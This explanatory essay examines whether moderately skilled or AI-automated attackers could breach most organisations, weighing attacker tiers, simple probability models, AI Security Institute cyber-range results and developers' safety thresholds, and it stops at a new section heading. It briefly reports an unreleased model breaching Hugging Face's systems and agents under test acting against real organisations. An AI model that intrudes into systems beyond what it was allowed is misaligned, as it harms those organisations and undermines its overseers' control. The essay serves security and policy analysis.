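# Could moderately skilled automated attackers breach most organisations?

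## What the claim says and how it can be tested

A computer intrusion is unauthorised entry into an organisation's systems, usually to steal data, extort money or spy. Until recently, an intrusion required either a person at a keyboard or a program written to do one fixed task. AI agents, which are language models that run commands and choose their next step from the results, can now carry out large parts of an intrusion themselves. This makes an old suspicion among security professionals more important: that a moderately skilled attacker who seriously tried would breach a typical organisation within days or weeks.

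The claim combines that suspicion with a newer one, that software can now be the attacker. Each needs separate evidence, because organisations could be as weak as suspected while AI agents remain too clumsy to breach them, and a very capable agent could still fail against most real networks.

### How an intrusion proceeds

An attacker first looks for a way in. This may be a published software flaw that the organisation has not patched, or a stolen, leaked or weak password. The attacker may also trick an employee into giving them access, which is called social engineering, or come through a supplier whose software or services the organisation trusts. More rarely, the attacker uses a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

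Any of these can yield a foothold, which is the first internal machine or account that the attacker controls. A foothold is often worth little in itself, since it may be one salesperson's laptop with no access to anything the attacker wants. So the attacker explores the network, collects more passwords, gains higher permissions and moves from machine to machine, a phase called lateral movement. The intrusion may end with the attacker stealing particular files, or with full takeover, which is administrator control over the whole network. With that control, the attacker can read, alter, lock or delete nearly everything the organisation keeps there.

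The chain of steps in an attack can be long. The British government's AI Security Institute built a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or measuring attacks, for the tests in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The range has 32 steps from the first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. At each step the attacker may get stuck, and on a real network somebody may also notice the attack.

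### Four words that change the claim

The meaning of "most organisations" depends on how one counts them. The great majority of businesses have fewer than ten employees. Many of these have almost no internal network, only a few laptops and some rented online services, and nobody whose job is security. If each business counts once, the claim is mainly about these small businesses, and lateral movement matters little. Large enterprises are few, but they hold much of the data and employ a large share of the workforce, and many of them pay for round-the-clock monitoring. Evidence about one group doesn't apply well to the other. The dispute is most interesting for organisations between a small office and a multinational bank, such as hospitals, manufacturers, town councils, and mid-sized firms with a real network and a small IT department.

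The meaning of "breach" varies just as much. In its broad sense, it covers any unauthorised access to an organisation's internal systems or data, from one employee's mailbox to full takeover. Someone who says nearly every organisation is open to a breach may therefore agree with someone who says few would lose their whole network. A breach figure is hard to interpret without knowing how far the access went.

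*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American policy institute RAND, provides a usable way to define "moderately skilled". The study, which examines how AI companies could protect their models from theft, sorts attacks into five tiers by the people, time and money behind them.

| Tier | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts |
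| 2 | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups; also insiders, who have fewer resources but existing access |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | Many leading state-sponsored groups |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists | Years | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states |

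The claim's moderately skilled attacker is in tier 2, meaning one competent professional with several weeks, up to $10,000 and some hacking infrastructure of their own, but no existing access to the target. The tiers grade operations rather than people, so a famous ransomware gang is running a tier 2 operation when it spends an afternoon on a target it cares little about, and a tier 3 operation when it prepares for months. Real breaches are therefore hard to use as evidence, since the victim often cannot tell how much effort the attacker spent. The scale also fits software imperfectly, because an AI agent may do in hours what takes a professional weeks. It makes sense to compare what the agent achieves with what a tier 2 operation could achieve, however long the agent takes.

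RAND also interviewed 32 experts and collected their estimates of how likely a single operation in each tier is to succeed with each technique against an average technology company with only commonplace protections. For tier 2, the experts' rough consensus was 60 to 80 percent for exploiting flaws that already have a patch and for social engineering. It was 40 to 60 percent for using exposed passwords and for widening access once inside, and 20 to 40 percent for finding and using a zero-day and for getting in through services and equipment the company uses.

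An attacker can try more than one way in. If exploiting unpatched flaws and social engineering each worked 60 percent of the time, independently of each other, at least one would work in 84 percent of cases (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). Their success is unlikely to be independent, because a company that neglects its updates probably neglects staff training too, so the combined figure should fall between 60 and 84 percent, which is still high.

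Yet these numbers support the claim less than they appear to. They are judgments rather than measurements, and they describe the most capable attacker within the tier. They also cover only single steps, and a step counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to stealing the company's AI models, even if much work remained. The estimates are for an average technology company, so applying them to a hospital or a town council is a guess at best. They do show that well-informed people found the claim plausible in 2024, before AI agents could do much of an attacker's work.

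*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with similar findings, kept the five tiers and asked 20 experts about attacks on AI companies' technical know-how. The experts judged that even tier 1 attackers, the amateurs, could exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems or use social engineering. The researchers think such attacks succeed mostly because of the defender's human and procedural failures, and need little sophistication.

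The remaining term, "automated", covers a range of programs. The simplest are scanners, which search the internet for machines with known weaknesses and often leave the break-in to somebody else. A worm copies itself from machine to machine without human direction. WannaCry, a worm released in 2017, reached hundreds of thousands of computers this way. But a worm can exploit only the weaknesses its author programmed it to use, so it can't spread into a network that lacks them. If worms count, the "automated" part of the claim has been true for decades, but only for organisations that had the flaw a worm exploited while it was spreading.

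AI agents are different because they can change their approach when something fails. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has described an attack in which an agent ran commands, exploited flaws, stole credentials and made tactical decisions, with human input at only a few key moments. Whether such an attack is fully automated depends on what the person did at those moments. Choosing the victim and approving the theft takes very little labour but may involve much of the judgment in an attack. A workable definition of an automated attacker is software that carries out most or all steps of an intrusion without a person directing each one. The agent Anthropic described meets this definition.

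### Success per attempt and breaches per year

Much of the argument about the claim comes from confusing two rates. The success rate per attempt is the chance that an attacker who seriously tries gets in within a stated time. The yearly breach rate is the share of organisations that attackers breach in a year. The yearly breach rate depends on how many attackers try as well as on the defences.

The share of organisations breached in a year does not by itself show how well protected they are, because it also depends on how many of them attackers seriously tried to breach. If attackers breached 4 in every 100 organisations, they may have seriously tried 5 and succeeded against 80 percent of those, in which case organisations are nearly defenceless. Or they may have tried all 100 once and succeeded against 4 percent, in which case organisations are rather well protected.

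If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and an organisation faces *n* serious attempts in a year, its chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that the attempts are independent. With *p* at 5 percent and 20 attempts, the chance is about 64 percent, so the number of attempts can matter as much as the quality of the defences. Real attempts are not quite independent, since a defence that stops one attacker will often stop the next who tries the same thing. The formula therefore exaggerates the danger of repeated attempts for an organisation with unusually good defences.

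The claim is about the success rate per attempt, not the share of organisations that will be breached this year. Automation may well affect both, but not equally. A professional who must spend three weeks on each target has to choose targets carefully. Someone who can run a thousand agents at once has less need to choose, so the number of attempts, *n*, could rise steeply even if the agents were no better at breaking in than the professional.

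This distinction also helps to classify the evidence. Penetration tests, which are authorised, time-limited attempts to break in, come closest to measuring success per attempt. Testers often get deep into a client's network, but the clients are organisations that chose to buy a test. Records of real breaches mostly give the yearly rate and contain little information about failed attacks. Cyber ranges isolate the attacker's ability, and AI agents have completed a simulated corporate takeover from start to finish, but on a network that nobody was defending. Intrusions by agents into real organisations avoid this artificiality, but only some come to light, and successes are more likely to be noticed than failures.

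### Who needs the answer

The claim matters directly to AI developers because some have tied their safety measures to the kinds of target that a model could break into. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. For cyberattack, OpenAI has described High as the ability to develop working zero-day exploits against "well-defended systems", or to give meaningful help with complex and stealthy intrusions into enterprises or industrial sites. Under the wording that OpenAI repeated in August 2026, a model reaches Critical if it can either develop functional zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or devise and execute novel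 attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

One model has met that standard. OpenAI announced in its *Path to Astra* (2026) that it was placing its Astra model at Critical, the first model at that level. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with strengthened protections described in its *Safety overview* (2026). By then the company was also rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported, after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

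All of this language is about strong targets. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union, has a middle tier for models that automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", below a top tier for "hardened targets". Its table of tiers gives no test for distinguishing these two kinds of target from each other or from an ordinary company. If the claim is true, most organisations are probably not even reasonably hardened, and a model could breach most of them well before it could defeat the targets these phrases describe. Such a model might still reach the middle tier, because OpenAI also counts the removal of bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. The severe harms OpenAI considers there include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Two thousand separate breaches costing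 half a million dollars each would also total $1 billion, though each would be far below that threshold.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), by contrast, the table of capability thresholds in the version that took effect in July has none for cyberattack. It covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Anthropic deals with cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with California's AI transparency law and which has its own system of tiers for models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every developer in that industry body has named advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

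After testing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the AI Security Institute concluded that it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself once it had access to a network. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. How alarming this is depends on how many organisations are weakly defended, which no test of a model can show. That number also affects how governments should spend public money. If most organisations can be breached by ordinary methods, installing updates promptly and controlling passwords and access better would do more good than defences against exotic attacks. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals to governments from October 2026, describes a brief "defender's window" in which AI may help those who fix weaknesses more than those who exploit them.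 It lists insecure software, weak access controls and underfunded maintenance among problems that have lasted for decades.

Insurers price cyber policies largely on past losses, which reflect the yearly breach rate. If that rate has been low because few attackers tried, rather than because defences work, a fall in the cost of attacking could make those prices badly wrong within a year or two.

### Three views

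Some people think a moderately skilled attacker could breach most organisations today, and that software can increasingly do the attacker's work. Others think real defences, especially the people and programs that watch for intruders, stop far more attacks than tests suggest. A third group thinks organisations are weak, but that attackers have left most of them alone because attacking them was not profitable, which cheap automation could change.

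## The case that most organisations can be breached

In April 2026 Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and security minister, Dan Jarvis, sent the country's business leaders an open letter, *AI cyber threats*. They wrote that the most serious attacks had for years relied on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI models were becoming able to do work that used to require "rare expertise". They expected criminals to target ordinary companies of every size, because "Attackers go where defences are weakest".

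In June, the heads of the American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand cyber agencies told company leaders that "breaches will occur". Their joint statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *statement on the AI shift in cyber risk*, also called unsupported systems "easy targets". That month Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said his agency still saw far too many significant incidents that were possible "because the fundamentals are not in place", according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* (2026).

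None of these officials said what share of organisations a competent attacker could breach. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that most successful attacks exploit simple weaknesses, such as outdated software and weak passwords, but that leaves out the attacks that failed. The nearest thing to an official estimate is in the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025. Its analysts thought it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace with AI-enabled threats and "a large proportion that are more vulnerable". That doesn't mean one professional could breach the more vulnerable systems in a few weeks. People who believe most organisations are that exposed rely mostly on argument.

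### One way in is enough

A defender has to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs only one that works. Penetration testers tell many stories that illustrate this. Testers at Rapid7 (2018), a security company, concluded after one job that however well a client patches and monitors its network, "sometimes all it takes is one weak password or one overly privileged account". Rapid7 (2025) described a tester who used a weak login and a badly configured database server to take control of a corporate network. Another tester plugged into an open network socket at a college and reached police databases and student grades. Companies that sell penetration tests naturally publish their best stories, so these examples show what can happen but not how often it does.

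A simple model shows how having many entry points can make a breach likely even if each one rarely fails. Suppose an organisation has *n* entry points, such as staff accounts and internet-facing machines, and each fails independently with probability *p*. All of them hold with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one way in is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same formula as for repeated attempts. With 1,000 entry points and a 0.5 percent chance of failure for each, that chance is about 99 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent, the defender would have to make each entry point nearly fifty times less likely to fail.

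The result depends heavily on size. With 100 entry points the same failure rate gives 39 percent, and with 20 it gives less than 10 percent. The argument is therefore strongest for large organisations and weakest for the very small firms that make up most businesses, unless those firms are much more careless.

Independence is again the most doubtful assumption, since weaknesses tend to cluster in badly run organisations. Suppose that one organisation in ten is careless and leaves 5 percent of its entry points open, while the other nine leave only one in 100,000 open. The average failure rate is still about 0.5 percent, but only about 11 percent of organisations with 1,000 entry points have any way in. If the weaknesses were spread evenly, the same average would leave nearly every organisation open. The formula also assumes that the attacker tries every entry point before anyone notices, and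 trying them all would be tedious for a person.

Even where the formula holds, it gives only the probability of gaining a foothold. In one test, Rapid7's testers took control of a client's machine through a flaw in a web application, but the account they had captured had too few rights for them to go further. The client's monitoring detected them and quickly cut off their access.

The defender's disadvantage also shrinks once both sides invest enough, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed in a 2019 model. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) takes that model as its starting point. Any fixed system has a finite number of flaws. When both sides invest little, the defender has probably missed any flaw the attacker finds, so further investment by both favours the attacker. When both invest heavily, the defender can plausibly find every flaw, and further investment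 favours the defender. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems change, and that new features, new staff and even security fixes can introduce new weaknesses.

Their main objection is that the model helps only defenders who invest. They think only a small percentage of companies resemble Google, which looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as its own. A large share are what they call "trailing-edge organizations", which rely on old software, have too few security staff and struggle to install updates promptly. This is about as close as the scholarly literature comes to the claim that most organisations are open to attack, and it shifts the question from the mathematics of entry points to why organisations leave them open.

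### Why old weaknesses persist

In 2025 the American cyber defence agency CISA and the US Coast Guard published their findings from a critical infrastructure organisation that had invited them to search its network for intruders. Many workstations shared the same administrator passwords, which never expired and were stored in plain text in scripts. With the organisation's permission, the team used one of these passwords to move from one workstation to another. An ordinary staff account could also connect from an office computer directly to the part of the network that held industrial control systems. Security people call a network with few internal barriers "flat", and an intruder who gets into one can reach much more of it. Casey Ellis, founder of the security company Bugcrowd, called the findings "very typical of older enterprise networks" in Security Boulevard's *CISA, Coast Guard Hunt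 Engagement Offer Path to Protect Critical Infrastructure* (2025).

Yet the team found no sign that anyone had broken in. Perhaps nobody had seriously tried, or perhaps an intruder had come and gone unnoticed. The team could not rule out an intruder because the organisation kept too few logs for some of the planned searches. The shared passwords worked only on workstations, not servers, so the team showed that lateral movement was easy but did not show that full takeover would be. One organisation that asked for help is weak evidence about the rest, though Coast Guard teams had reported several of the same problems elsewhere.

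These faults are well understood, and the advice on fixing them is old. They persist largely because repairs interrupt work. Installing an update may mean stopping a machine that a hospital ward or a production line needs, and it may break other software that depends on the old version. Dividing up a flat network requires finding out which systems need to communicate, often by cutting a connection and waiting for users to report problems. Using one administrator password for hundreds of machines makes them easier for a small team to maintain.

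Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, blames the backlog on a habit of putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. Some of the backlog may be impossible to fix, and in the same May 2026 warning the agency cautioned that organisations may have to give up old technology they cannot secure, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. Whitehouse's colleague Paul Chichester told a London conference, "We all have systems we can't patch," as Witts (2026) reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. If that is true even of careful organisations, weaknesses are less clustered than in the example above, which makes the one-way-in argument somewhat stronger again.

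A careful organisation's security also depends on the software it buys. Someone who led a bank's response to the worms of the early 2000s recalls in Lawfare that the worms got in through flaws in Microsoft's products, although the bank had a strong security team and a vulnerability management programme.

### Other people's losses

Disruption would matter less if organisations bore the full cost of being breached. A company that loses its customers' data pays for the clean-up and perhaps loses some business, but it is rarely liable for the harm to those customers, so it has reason to spend less on security than would be best for everyone.

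Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb introduced the standard model of security spending in 2002. In their model, a firm's expected loss is the probability of an attack, times the probability that the attack succeeds, times the damage. Each additional pound spent on security lowers the probability of success by less than the one before. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) recounts their proof that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to the probability of success, a firm should never spend more than about 37 percent of its expected loss. A firm that expects to lose £100,000 a year would therefore spend at most about £37,000.

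Gordon and colleagues later extended the model to cover losses to customers and suppliers. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), including these outside losses raises the best level of spending for society by at most 37 percent of their value. If the same breaches cost customers and suppliers another £200,000 a year, the increase is at most £74,000. That brings the ceiling to £111,000, three times what the firm would spend in its own interest. Gordon's group found that most organisations underinvest when outside losses are counted, according to *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* (2017), and thought governments were justified in considering regulation or incentives.

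Connected organisations can also rely on one another's precautions instead of paying for their own. *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks* (2008) models strong protection as rather like a public good. Once enough members of a network have paid for it, the remaining risk to any other member is too small to justify the cost, so some never pay. AI agents create a newer version of this problem, because a company that gives an agent access to many systems gets the benefit, while a compromised agent can also harm customers and partners. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) therefore concludes that companies may deploy such agents more widely than is good for society.

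Survey figures are consistent with most organisations being vulnerable. Murphy and Stone cite the British government's finding that only 40 percent of businesses had adopted two-factor login, 32 percent had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year. Very small firms strongly influence any such percentages.

The economic argument shows that firms spend less on security than would be best for society, but not how much less. A firm can spend a third of the best amount and still stop most moderately skilled attackers, if the cheapest precautions provide most of the protection. Low spending may also be sensible for a firm that attackers have no reason to target, and Murphy and Stone accept that this may have been the case before capable AI.

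### Software in place of skilled people

On this view, many organisations are weak, and they have not all been breached mainly because there are too few competent attackers. Murphy and Stone write that there are many trained attackers, but far fewer than there are vulnerable companies, partly because the software industry pays well for the same skills. They cite earlier research that found it took about three weeks on average to turn a known flaw into a working attack.

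The security writer Bruce Schneier describes the change as a separation of skill from ability. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026), he recalls a hacker group that told the US Senate in 1998 that it could take down the internet in 30 minutes, and had the skill to do at least part of what it claimed. "Script kiddies" needed very little skill because they ran tools that others had written, and they increased the number of potential attackers. Schneier thinks AI is now doing the same on a much larger scale, since most current models can carry out attacks with minimal prompting. Adkins, Evron and Schneier had already predicted in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) that AI would turn "rare expertise into commodity capabilities", though they called their scenarios for AI-assisted defence speculation.

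Officials were more cautious at first. In its May 2025 assessment the NCSC judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved. Less than a year later Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AI cyber capabilities were accelerating "even faster than had been previously envisaged", doubling every four months instead of every eight. However, the NCSC's forecast was about advanced attacks, and the claim that most organisations can be breached requires only ordinary ones. Horne told Sky News in April 2026 that the new models were "not finding new attacks, they're just exposing more security vulnerabilities", as Manthorpe (2026) reported in *UK's top cybersecurity chief warns against AI threats*. He meant this partly as reassurance, but it should do little to reassure organisations that still have old vulnerabilities.

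Defenders can use the same models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) expected AI to tip the balance towards attackers only under certain conditions, one being that attackers get capabilities that some defenders lack. The NCSC thought this condition likely to hold, since it saw only a "remote chance" that every defender would have access to AI by 2027. Access alone may not help much, because a model can list urgent repairs in an afternoon, but an IT department of three people still has to carry them out without stopping the business.

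The forum essay *Security Complacency Meets Frontier AI* argues that once attacks are automated, even a success rate of a couple of percent would overwhelm incident responders. A rate that low could well be disastrous, but it would contradict the claim that a serious attempt usually succeeds. Automation could also raise the success rate per attempt, because software could check all of a thousand entry points where a person would have stopped after fifty.

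### What the view predicts

Much of this case rests on reasoning about incentives and asymmetries between attackers and defenders. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), which had AI agents attack and defend the same targets under identical conditions, calls for settling such claims with experiments that gradually add real obstacles, such as slow, staged updates. It does not claim that the attacker's advantages disappear on working networks with old systems.

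If the view is right, competent testers using ordinary methods should be able to get inside most organisations they attack within a few weeks, including those that have bought the usual security products. Where there is a real internal network, they should often go on to take full control of it. AI agents should be able to do the same on networks where people and software are watching for them. If agents succeed only on undefended test ranges, it remains open whether automated attackers could breach most organisations.

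If most organisations can be breached, real attackers should also seldom need zero-days. This is a weak test, because attackers who choose the weakest victims would leave the same record even if most organisations were strong. A rise in attempts is a better test, because breaches should rise with it and spread to organisations that attackers used to ignore. The NCSC has made a forecast of this kind, that by 2028 attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale across Britain's critical infrastructure. The Record's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure* (2026) quotes the agency as calling this "highly likely", while RUSI's summary has only "likely".

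The view would be much harder to defend if attempts multiplied but breaches barely increased, or if the monitoring that a mid-sized firm can afford usually caught a moderately skilled attacker soon after they first got in.

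## The case that real defences stop more than tests suggest

*Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, states that attackers "need only succeed once", which describes getting in. Once inside, an intruder usually still has many steps to take before reaching anything worth stealing, and each may alert somebody. People who put more trust in real defences argue that the defender is then the one who needs to succeed only once, by noticing any of those steps.

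### The odds of staying unnoticed

This argument rests on a model as simple as the one for entry points. Suppose an intruder must take *k* steps after gaining a foothold, and each step independently has probability *q* of going unnoticed. The probability that defenders notice none of the steps is *q*^*k*. With *q* at 0.9 and 20 steps, that is about 12 percent, so defenders would notice about 88 percent of intrusions even if they missed 90 percent of individual steps.

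This holds no matter how easy it is to get in. In the earlier example of an organisation with 1,000 entry points, the attacker had a 99 percent chance of gaining a foothold but only about a 12 percent chance of getting in and then completing 20 steps unnoticed. Someone can therefore accept the argument about entry points and still doubt that a moderately skilled attacker could take over most networks.

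Small changes in either number matter a great deal, as these chances of completing the whole chain unnoticed show:

| Chance that one step goes unnoticed | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% |

The argument is strongest for organisations with a real internal network and some monitoring. It is weaker for very small firms, which may be only two or three steps from losing everything, because short chains favour the intruder. It also applies more to full takeover than to breaches in the broad sense, since an intruder whom the defenders throw out at the tenth step has already had unauthorised access to internal systems and may have read a good deal.

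### Ground that the defender has arranged

The NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI) made the defenders' case in a joint post of March 2026, *Why Cyber Defenders Need to Be Ready for Frontier AI*. In it, Paul J and Alan Steer wrote that defenders can "shape the battlefield", meaning that they can arrange their own systems to hinder an intruder. According to the summary in *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, the defender configures and watches the network, while the attacker has to adapt to it. Defenders can also share what they learn openly, although this advantage is only partial because criminals trade tools and stolen access too.

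In the model, a defender can increase *k* or lower *q*. Dividing a flat network into separate parts adds steps. A decoy administrator account lowers *q* sharply at one step, because no employee has any reason to use it and any login is therefore suspicious. One good decoy can reduce the intruder's chance of success more than modest improvements at every step. If all 20 steps go unnoticed 99 percent of the time, the intruder has an 82 percent chance of completing the chain. If one of those steps instead has a 70 percent chance of setting off an alarm, the intruder's chance drops to 25 percent.

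AI may help defenders. The joint post predicted that language models would connect faint signals across many logs, which could reveal slow intrusions that never trigger an ordinary alarm. NCC Group, a British security company, lists other advantages for defenders. They can use the most capable models more easily, since attackers have to hide their activity from the companies that run those models. Defensive knowledge also gets into training data more readily than the newest attack techniques, which their inventors keep secret. When both sides use AI to look for flaws, defenders fix the ones they find, which leaves fewer for attackers.

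The first of these advantages may not last long. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and the NCSC expects such models to match the cyber abilities of today's leading models during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, predicts that AI tools will expose some organisations until defenders use the same tools to find and fix their weaknesses.

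Most of these people are describing what defenders could do. J and Steer warned that defenders' advantage narrows where basic security is weak, and that AI will "amplify both strengths and weaknesses". AISI's notice announcing their post, *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, said organisations can build foundations now to "retain a defender advantage". In June, *Frontier AI* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, told network defenders that effective security controls remained the best line of defence as AI uncovers more flaws. None of this shows that most organisations have built those foundations, and the evidence about shared passwords and flat networks suggests that many have not.

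### Attackers that make mistakes

Long attack chains also give an automated attacker more chances to go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described an attacker who had automated 80 to 90 percent of the effort in an intrusion. But according to the report, no general-purpose AI system was known to have carried out a real attack from start to finish. The report attributed this to unreliability over long sequences, in which systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done, and could not recover from simple errors without human help.

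That was the position at the start of 2026. Part of it is now out of date, because models have since completed whole simulated takeovers and agents under test have acted against real organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* discloses one such case.

Automated attackers' mistakes help defenders by ending some attacks outright and making others easier to notice, since each repeated attempt adds a log entry. J and Steer reported that AI attackers set off security alerts that an organisation with effective monitoring could detect. Nine months later, the NCSC still thought that attacks by the newest models would probably be detectable, according to KBY Technologies.

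It is unclear how far this noise reflects a lack of ability, because AISI's ranges did not penalise models for setting off alerts and so gave them no reason to be quiet. AISI has said that its latest results do not show whether a model could avoid detection in a live network.

### Which attacks get counted

Much of the alarming evidence comes from places where defences were absent or had already failed. AISI said the ranges it used to test Claude Mythos Preview lacked active defenders and defensive software, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. The harder range in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, but still no security team. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026)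 cautioned against reading the result as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* reports a similar gap in defensive work. When officials used AI to look for flaws in the government's own code, a high benchmark score did not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities. Attackers presumably also do somewhat worse on working systems than on benchmarks.

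Breach reports have a different bias, because they describe only victims. Suppose one organisation in five is weak and falls to 80 percent of serious attempts, while the other four fall to 5 percent. If attackers make one serious attempt on each, weak organisations will make up 80 percent of the victims. An investigator who sees only victims would conclude that organisations generally have terrible defences, even though only a fifth of attempts succeed. Penetration tests also have a selection problem, because clients choose to buy them.

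Security companies sell more when their customers are frightened. Chris Anley, chief scientist at NCC Group, which sells security services, called AI-enabled attacks "the new normal" and urged organisations to invest in faster detection, robust controls and defensive AI, according to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*. The advice may be good, but NCC Group stands to gain if people follow it.

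It is hard to say how much vendors' commercial interest distorts the picture. A security company needs customers to believe both that the danger is great and that protection works, so it has little to gain from saying that a competent attacker will always get through. Anley's warning and NCC Group's list of defenders' advantages both fit these incentives. Officials at the NCSC, which has no product to sell, are worried too. Commercial interest is a good reason to distrust a vendor's statistics about how many firms are exposed, but it is not enough to dismiss the claim itself.

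### Alarms that nobody answers

The model's 12 percent depends on someone acting when a step shows up in a log. Many organisations keep logs that nobody reads, or too few logs to be useful, as CISA's team found at the critical infrastructure organisation it searched. Where people do watch the logs, they may dismiss an important alert among hundreds of unimportant ones.

If defenders respond in time to a fraction *r* of the steps that trigger an alert, the intruder survives each step with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)*r*. When *q* is 0.9 and defenders respond in time to only one alert in five, the intruder survives each step 98 percent of the time and completes 20 steps 67 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent if they responded in time to every alert.

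Differences between organisations similarly weaken the argument. If half of all organisations watch nothing and the other half notice 20 percent of steps, the average step still goes unnoticed 90 percent of the time. But the intruder always succeeds against the first half and almost never against the second, so about 51 percent of intrusions succeed overall. Clustering, which weakened the argument that one way in is enough, therefore weakens the reply too. In both calculations, some organisations are very hard to take over and others have almost nothing to stop an intruder.

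The faster an attack is, the more likely defenders are to respond too late. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours to solve AISI's hardest range and 5 hours 18 minutes at its fastest (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). A median run that began at six in the evening would end at about half past nine the next morning, when an IT department that works office hours would be reading its first alerts. The range had no defenders, so the model could work at full speed. On a monitored network, an attacker might have to go more slowly to avoid being noticed, unless it expected to finish before anyone reacted.

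Software can isolate a machine or block an account within seconds, faster than a person could, but it may act on the wrong one. In the NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Martin (2026) explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when something works, and when it fails it can usually try something else. Defenders often have no clear sign that they have succeeded, and a mistaken action can shut down the business it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each action and answer for it. Chismon does not think automated defence is ready to be relied on yet.

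This argument is awkward for the joint post, which described automated response as one of the main ways AI could help. J and Steer also acknowledged that an incorrect response could do more harm than the attack. The two positions are compatible if defenders automate only actions they can easily reverse, such as cutting off one laptop for an hour. They would still need someone on duty at all hours to handle the other actions.

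An attacker who is caught can also try again. Constantin gives a median cost of $168 for each of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs, so a moderately skilled attacker's $10,000 budget would pay for nearly 60. If each attempt had an independent 12 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be just over 70 percent. The chance would be lower if all ten targeted the same organisation, because those attempts would not be independent. Getting caught sets an attacker back much less if they try a different organisation each time.

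### Where the difference should appear

The clearest test would be to add defenders to the range. If this view is right, an agent that takes over an unmonitored network every time should fail much more often when the network has endpoint detection and response (EDR) and people following up its alerts. EDR is software that watches computers for signs of attack and can isolate them. AISI intends to build ranges with such defences, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A red-team exercise, in which defenders can try to stop the attack, should also end in full takeover less often than an ordinary penetration test of a similar organisation.

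If the chain argument is right, many real intrusions should stop at the foothold or soon after, and full takeovers should be concentrated in organisations that had little monitoring. If monitored organisations lose their whole networks about as often as unmonitored ones of the same size, the argument is wrong in practice.

If this view is right, a surge in attempts should also produce many more alerts and contained intrusions without a matching surge in serious losses. Martin wrote in September 2026 that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. This is only weak support for the view, because defences may be holding or attackers may not have tried very hard yet.

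## The case that organisations are weak but attacking them did not pay

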